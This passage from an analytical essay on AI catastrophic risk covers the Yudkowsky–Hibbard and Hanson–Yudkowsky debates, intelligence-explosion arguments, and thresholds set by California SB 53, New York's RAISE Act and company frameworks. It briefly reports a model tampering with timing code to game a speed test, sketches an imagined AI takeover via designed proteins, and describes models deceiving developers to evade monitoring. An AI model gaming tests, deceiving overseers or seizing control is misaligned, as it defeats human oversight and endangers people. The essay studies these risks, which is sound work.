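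In a technical failure, the builders choose a good goal but the code does something else. Yudkowsky's example is a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted 100 photographs held back from training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns that the story may be apocryphal and says he could not find a first-hand report.

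Yudkowsky applies the lesson to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky asks whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by helping people, so its behaviour looks right. The fault appears once the machine is powerful enough to produce smiles more easily in other ways, and by then its builders may be unable to correct it.

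In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. Reinforcement learning is a general framework in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it reward, and it need not use the kind of network in the tank story. Hibbard also found the smiley-face example contradictory, because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a drawing from a face.

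Yudkowsky responded most fully in his email of 12 June 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from smiley faces, but denied that it would therefore classify them as its designers wished. Suppose the training examples contain three human smiles marked as good and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as bad. The rules "count human smiles" and "count anything shaped like a smile" both fit these examples perfectly. They give different results only for smiley faces, which the training set does not contain, and greater intelligence cannot show the machine which rule its designers had in mind unless it is already trying to find out.

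Hibbard had by then changed his design. In his email of 7 June 2006, he rejected the idea of fixing in advance how the machine recognizes emotions, and proposed that it keep learning to do so. His email of 15 June added that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn the human consensus that a smiley face is not a person. Yudkowsky objected that the same kind of problem would remain, because the machine might count tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

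The behaviour of modern systems supports part of each argument. Language models have learned ordinary human categories very well, as Hibbard expected, and can easily tell a smiley face from a person. But they do not always do what people want, even when they understand it. The testing organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the code that measured the time. When asked afterwards, the model acknowledged that the user had not intended this. Cheating on a test is far less serious than filling a galaxy with smiley faces, but it contradicts Hibbard's view that such failures must come from a lack of intelligence.

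Researchers still discuss designs similar to his second one. In 2025 the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested that a neural network could calculate an AI's reward from measurements such as heart rate or exam results, and that users' satisfaction could help to adjust the network. A critic argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this plan still does not ensure that the AI will have the right goals.

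### Sudden gains in intelligence

Yudkowsky doubts that people would have time to correct each mistake before the next, more capable machine arrived. An AI that was good at designing AI could improve itself, then use its greater ability to make further improvements, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good had described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. It dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. The builders added material steadily, but at the 57th layer *k* could pass 1 and the reactor's behaviour changed completely. They ran it at *k* = 1.0006. Two minutes contained about 1,200 generations of neutrons, and 1.0006 multiplied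 by itself 1,200 times is about 2, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. If a small fraction of the neutrons had not emerged after a delay of several seconds, it would have doubled about every tenth of a second.

If each improvement an AI made to itself led to an average of 0.9994 further improvements (*k* = 0.9994), the first would start a chain of about 1,700 on average, which would then stop. If *k* were 1.0006, the expected number of improvements would be infinite. Slow progress in AI research is therefore weak evidence that an AI's own progress would be slow. However, the analogy does not show that *k* will ever exceed 1, because improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

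Yudkowsky gives other reasons to expect a jump. Humans have only about three times as much brain as chimpanzees, and six times as much prefrontal cortex, but can do far more. An AI might also acquire much more hardware after a promising demonstration, or by taking over computers on the internet. People may also misjudge how close the jump is, because they see a large gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, which is tiny on the scale of possible minds.

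Yudkowsky writes that physics would allow a brain a million times faster than ours, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. In one route to power that he imagines, such a mind works out how to design proteins, orders the necessary DNA by email, and persuades or pays someone to mix the contents of the vials. The result is a primitive molecular machine that can build better ones. The whole process might take about a week. An AI with the wrong goal could then harm people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Yudkowsky presents this route as an illustration, and warns elsewhere in the chapter that added detail makes a story less probable.

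Hanson, the economist who wrote the book's chapter on social collapse, disputed this scenario in blog posts in late 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and becomes able to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team set out to build tools that would help it build better tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to that kind of dominance. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

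Hanson also listed conditions that would allow one competitor to pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or advantages that accumulate with each win. Leaks of information and shared standards make such a lead harder to gain. Hanson attributed the wider spread of gains from farming and industry, compared with earlier transitions, mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered most was how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

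Hanson accepted that growth could accelerate dramatically. His chapter in the 2008 book describes four modes of growth, from animals with larger brains to modern industry, each more than a hundred times faster than the last. World output was doubling about every 15 years, so another such step would cut the doubling time to less than two months. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the acceleration would occur in one project or across the whole economy.

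The evidence so far fits Hanson's picture better. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found that the length of the software tasks that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This progress has been rapid but fairly smooth, and several companies have stayed close together. Protein folding also turned out differently from how Yudkowsky had used it, as an example of a breakthrough that might decide a race between two AIs. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020. The company published its code the following year, and an academic group released a rival program at the same time.

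Sudden gains do occur in narrower settings. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own practice games and score them perfectly. A program cannot do this for much scientific and engineering work. Steady progress so far does not rule out a later leap. Fermi's reactor, for example, showed no sign of a runaway reaction until it was nearly complete.

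### One project, or everyone

Yudkowsky bases his strategy on his views about speed. He distinguishes plans that require everyone to cooperate, which he considers unworkable, from plans that require a majority and plans that a single well-funded group can carry out. A majority might be enough if the first powerful AI could not do catastrophic damage alone, because laws and shared methods could then make most AIs safe, and the safe AIs could contain the rest.

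If the first AI to pass some threshold could overpower all opposition, the outcome would depend on its goals. A single group would then have to get Friendly AI right at the first attempt, before anyone less careful succeeded. Yudkowsky thought this was the most likely case, and that people should prepare for it because the same preparations would also work in easier cases. He also thought a plan that one group could carry out was more practical, because raising $100 million is much easier than changing world politics.

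MIRI has since moved away from this position. It now believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, and that governments could prevent this through "a sufficiently aggressive policy response", the kind of broad political action that Yudkowsky considered so difficult in 2008. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, an online discussion, participants disagree about whether the original plan helped to start the race it was meant to win. One participant claims that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of general AI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky. Another objects that giving talks and introducing people to investors were separate from the plan to build Friendly AI, and could have happened without it.

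Yudkowsky also argued in the chapter that Friendly AI should come before molecular nanotechnology. A friendly superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology, while the powerful computers nanotechnology might provide would make AI easier to build but no safer. His early forecasts, quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, help explain his concern. He had expected a nanotechnological war before 2015 and self-improving AI around 2020. The weapons for such a war do not exist, so the ordering problem has not arisen in the form he feared.

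His more general point about computing power has held up well. He argued that faster hardware reduces how much researchers must understand to build AI. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through enormous trial and error and no understanding. He feared that AI would emerge from powerful but opaque techniques, and he specifically mentioned neural networks. In a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, published by Open Philanthropy, one participant thought the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", very different from a system designed for safety from the beginning. Today's leading models are huge neural networks, and their developers cannot fully explain how they work.

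Yudkowsky underestimated layered neural networks trained by backpropagation, a method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors. He compared early researchers who expected intelligence from such networks to alchemists, but nearly all advanced AI is now based on them. He also wrote that only missing knowledge separated humanity from dangerous AI, and that building it would not require large installations comparable to uranium centrifuges. But developers have trained the most capable models in very large data centres, which governments can find and regulate more easily than he expected.

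### A disaster with no middle range

AI easily meets the book's definition, which requires only a subjective risk of sufficient harm. It fits less well with the book's account of how catastrophes work because, as the editors concede, superintelligence may leave people "either completely safe or altogether doomed". Hanson's chapter shows how much depends on whether outcomes between these two extremes are possible.

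Hanson writes his power law for past disasters as a formula. If *S* is a disaster's severity, the chance of exceeding some level *s* in a given period is roughly

*P*(*S* > *s*) = *ks*<sup>−*α*</sup>,

where *k* is a constant, unrelated to Fermi's, and *α* measures how quickly larger disasters become rarer. Measured by deaths, *α* is about 1.4 for tornadoes and terrorist attacks but only 0.41 for wars and earthquakes. With *α* at 0.41, a war ten times as deadly is only about 2.6 times as rare.

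To estimate the risk of extinction, Hanson must extend this pattern far beyond anything on record, and his result varies more than 3,000-fold depending on what he assumes about the last survivors. If deaths simply rise with severity until nobody is left, his illustrative figures, based on wars, give a chance of extinction of about 1 in 1,000 per year. The chance falls below 1 in 3 million per year if some people are much harder to kill than others because they live in remote places, have more supplies or are in better health.

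The difference also determines which precautions are useful. If people vary in their ability to survive, a disaster may leave a population close to the minimum needed for recovery, which Hanson takes to be about 100 people living near one another. A refuge could then save the species. If people hardly vary, he sees little point in preparing specifically for near-extinction, and only preventing the disaster would help.

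A hostile superintelligence is an extreme example of this second kind. It could search for survivors, and distance or stored food would give little protection against something able to rearrange the planet. We also have no series of smaller superintelligence disasters from which to estimate *α*. Hanson's methods for wars and plagues are therefore almost no help in estimating how likely this disaster is or working out how to survive it.

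Less capable AI could cause harm at every level of severity. Yudkowsky himself says that if advanced AIs turned out to be like unusually gifted people, a hostile one would be little more dangerous than a hostile human genius. An AI failure that cut off electricity or disabled the banks could also cause the kind of social collapse Hanson describes. How well AI fits alongside the book's other risks therefore depends largely on whether AI can gain intelligence suddenly. If Hanson is right, societies will probably see smaller AI disasters first and can learn from them, whereas on Yudkowsky's view the first serious one may leave no chance to recover.

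## How "catastrophic risk" is used of AI today

Many of the AI disasters that laws and company policies now call catastrophic would be far too small to count as global catastrophes in the 2008 book. Under a California law, a single incident that seriously injures 51 people qualifies as catastrophic, while some researchers reserve the word for harm to hundreds of millions. When a company says its new model poses a low catastrophic risk, readers need to know which definition it is using to tell which harms it considers unlikely.

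### Catastrophe and extinction

Researchers disagree about how large a catastrophe must be and whether extinction counts as one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, for example several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. The 2008 editors left it vague whether a death toll of that size would qualify. Like them, Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. The definition must include disruption for this to hold, because AI could permanently take power from humanity without killing millions of people.

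*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at about 10% of the world's population, or some 820 million people. The Global Challenges Foundation uses the same percentage but counts deaths, while Grey and Segerie count everyone affected. Mass unemployment could therefore qualify even if nobody died, and COVID-19 could qualify because the lockdowns of 2020 disrupted the lives of far more than a tenth of humanity. Grey and Segerie reproduce a later version of Bostrom's grid but do not specify how badly people must be affected to count. One of their examples is a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial system, which would directly affect 10% of the world's population only if the nation were India or China.

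Like Sundaram and Mani, Grey and Segerie count a disaster as catastrophic only if humanity can eventually recover from it, which leaves out extinction. Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance of a huge AI disaster from which humanity recovers, and a separate 5% chance of one from which it never does. On this forecast, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 15% under Chin's definition but 10% under Grey and Segerie's.

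A third possibility is that the two categories partly overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count three outcomes as existential catastrophes: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. They point out that a death toll cannot measure all three, since a disaster could kill billions and still leave survivors able to rebuild, and a large, healthy population could permanently lose control of its future.

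Let *C* be a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, and *E* any of the three existential outcomes. If *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three once *C* has happened, then

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*)(1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*).

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for the formula, but an invented example shows why the last term matters. If *P*(*C*) is 10% and *Q* is 0.8, existential outcomes that involve a catastrophe have a probability of 2%. A 3% chance that humanity loses control gradually, without a catastrophe, would bring the total to 5%. More than half of the existential risk would then lie outside the category that is supposed to contain it.

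In the gradual route, institutions hand tasks to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, and each transfer may be sensible. Eventually people might keep their formal authority but have no realistic way to change what the systems do. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence of growing dependence does not establish this outcome, because people often delegate work and later take it back, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why nobody could reverse it. They also acknowledge that deciding which kinds of human influence matter is partly a value judgement, so their scheme is still subject to the dispute over what humanity's "potential" consists of.

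### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.

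The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

Legislators changed the number of people in the threshold while writing the bill. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the number as more than 100, with the same billion-dollar figure.

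*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, describes a similar change to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that removed the prohibition, replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", and lowered the threshold for deaths and serious injuries to more than 50 people.

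The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost word for word the Californian one (New York State Senate, 2026). Under both laws, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. Without that rule, a fall in an AI company's share price could be enough to meet the billion-dollar threshold.

Companies have also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave similar figures for catastrophic risk.

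| Document | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 book, too small to qualify | Global catastrophic risk | 10,000 dead | $10 billion |
| 2008 book, large enough to qualify | Global catastrophic risk | 10 million dead | $10 trillion |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE as first signed | Critical harm | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion or more |
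| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Catastrophic risk | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Several million dead, for example | No figure |
| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 820 million affected | No figure |

The death threshold in SB 53 is 200,000 times lower than the 10 million deaths that would qualify in the 2008 book, and 200 times lower than the 10,000 that Bostrom and Ćirković said would not qualify. A frontier model that crashed one full airliner would meet it. The law's threshold for financial damage is 10,000 times lower than the amount they said would qualify and 10 times lower than the amount they said would not. The gap in human harm is wider than these ratios suggest, because the law also counts serious injuries.

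OpenAI's thresholds for deaths and economic damage fall in different places on the 2008 scale. A few thousand deaths would be too few to qualify, but hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is well into the range the editors left undecided. The 2008 book's figures work out to $1 million per death, compared with $20 million per casualty in SB 53 and roughly $100 million in OpenAI's framework. The newer thresholds are therefore much more sensitive to deaths, relative to money, than the original one was.

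The legal category is also narrower in ways unrelated to size. The 2008 definition includes any danger that people cannot rule out, however unlikely, while SB 53 requires a foreseeable and material risk. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so a model that contributed to 40 deaths on each of ten occasions would not meet the threshold. It exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which would apparently exclude a nuclear war that began with the military's lawful use of AI. Gradual and permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki consider existential, could also fall outside California's definition, because it might involve no incident, injuries or property damage.

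### What the low threshold is for

The threshold in SB 53 determines which risks companies must look for in advance. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause harm on this scale and what it will do about it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. If the threshold were 10 million deaths, a company could leave a model that might help terrorists kill thousands out of these documents.

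Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of them already published safety policies voluntarily. The law makes this compulsory, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Developers must report some incidents even if no one has been hurt. California gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The term also includes a loss of control that injures even one person. New York requires the same reports within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert the authorities within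 24 hours.

California's legislators wrote that prompt reporting would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, similarly argues that governments cannot track the risks unless developers disclose what their systems can do.

A low threshold works best when small and large disasters have the same causes. If a model could help someone make a weapon capable of killing 60 people, it might also help them make one capable of killing many more, so checking for the smaller harm is a reasonable way to look for the larger one. A low threshold works less well for the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky feared, which might have no smaller version. Reports of deception are more useful for that risk, because a model that hides its actions from its developer could be a warning even if it has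 harmed nobody.

This usage makes risk assessments easy to misread. The definition has legal force, because SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. But a member of the public who reads that such a risk is "low" may think of human extinction, when the term also covers an incident with 51 injuries. A reader told that the risk is "significant" may be alarmed for the same reason. American law now uses similar words for very different things, since the federal Act of 2022 reserves "global catastrophic risk" for events that could set back civilization worldwide.

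Brookings and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* both describe the law's threshold as more than 50 deaths, omitting the serious injuries that the text also counts. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to meet its obligations in California and under the European Union's code of practice for AI. The document uses "systemic risk" to cover both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones. It also says that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk", and the official threshold in one framework is dozens of times higher than in the other.

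### From a number of deaths to a test

OpenAI says it set the higher bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A company cannot directly test whether a model would cause thousands of deaths, so the Preparedness Framework turns the threshold into levels of capability. OpenAI identifies a way a model could lead to severe harm, describes what the model would have to be able to do, and then looks for tests of that ability. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the "High" level, and for a model at the "Critical" level it must also have them during development.

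OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In the 2025 version, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualify. Nuclear weapons and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards are on a separate list for further research. Bostrom and Ćirković had objected to studying only the risks that suit rigorous methods. OpenAI's second list partly meets that objection, but the dangers that are hardest to measure are still subject to weaker rules.

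The framework's Critical level for cybersecurity includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The 2025 text told OpenAI to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its Astra model had come close to this level. New monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and that releasing it would require stronger safeguards. The threshold applied without a disaster on the scale of the footnote's thousands of deaths, as it was meant to, but a company that writes its own thresholds can also revise them as its models approach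 them.

### A hazard of its own, or an amplifier

The definitions leave open where AI belongs in a list of global risks. One view ranks it as a separate danger. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, using the same words at the United Nations in September 2023.

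Some researchers consider the danger substantial. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% in *My views on "doom"* (2023). He has long worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading. This is one expert's judgement, but the danger he describes does not require a virus, a warhead or a malicious user.

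Druzin and colleagues give a legal reason for treating AI separately. They find that the main rules on AI deal with particular problems such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety, and that even the EU's AI Act does not directly address extinction. If every regulator considers only how AI affects its own field, nobody is responsible for the possibility that humans lose control of it. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to act under the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible.

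Their argument relies heavily on the agreement that the risk is "non-zero". That condition is very weak, since under it governments would also have to regulate particle colliders as a threat to the planet. They also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe is much weaker than thinking it probably will, and we can't tell from the answer whether respondents had in mind a rogue AI or people using AI to start a nuclear war. Those who share Christiano's view have a stronger case for regulation, because it does not rest on a tiny probability.

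The other view is that AI mainly worsens dangers that already exist. Angela Kellett's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an 18-month project on nuclear weapons, biosecurity, cyberattacks and military uses of AI. It concludes that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks and how they interact. RAND took much the same approach in its earlier assessment for Congress.

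This approach can use the agencies, treaties and experts that governments already have for nuclear and biological weapons. Better disease surveillance would help against an engineered virus whether or not its makers had used AI, so officials can support it without settling any argument about superintelligence. The weakness is that the approach starts from a list of known hazards, and a takeover by AI or a slow loss of human influence is not a faster version of any of them. Kellett writes that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk", which allows for some new ones.

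The two views can both be right about different dangers. SB 53 covers both a model that helps a person build a weapon and one that escapes control, and OpenAI tracks both biological weapons and AI self-improvement. The choice between the views matters more when an analyst adds risks up. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the analyst could count the resulting pandemic twice, under "AI" and under "engineered pandemics". The analyst could avoid this by counting under "AI" only disasters that could not happen without it, but the figure for AI would then leave out much of the harm AI contributes to.

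### Extinction and present harms

Some critics reject both approaches because both emphasize catastrophe. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that hypothetical dangers were distracting people from harm that AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Chin cites a related argument that money should go towards reducing the risks of more limited AI systems before those of a hypothetical superintelligence. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased decisions about jobs and loans.

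Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about existential risk crowds out concern about immediate harms. In their survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about research grants or legislators' time, which are limited in a way that worry is not. On legislation, Druzin and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that existing rules cover present harms and ignore extinction.

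Part of this dispute also depends on the definition. Grey and Segerie would call widespread unemployment or the concentration of power catastrophic if it affected enough people. Neither would count under SB 53, however many people it affected, unless it resulted from a single incident that also caused the required injuries or damage.
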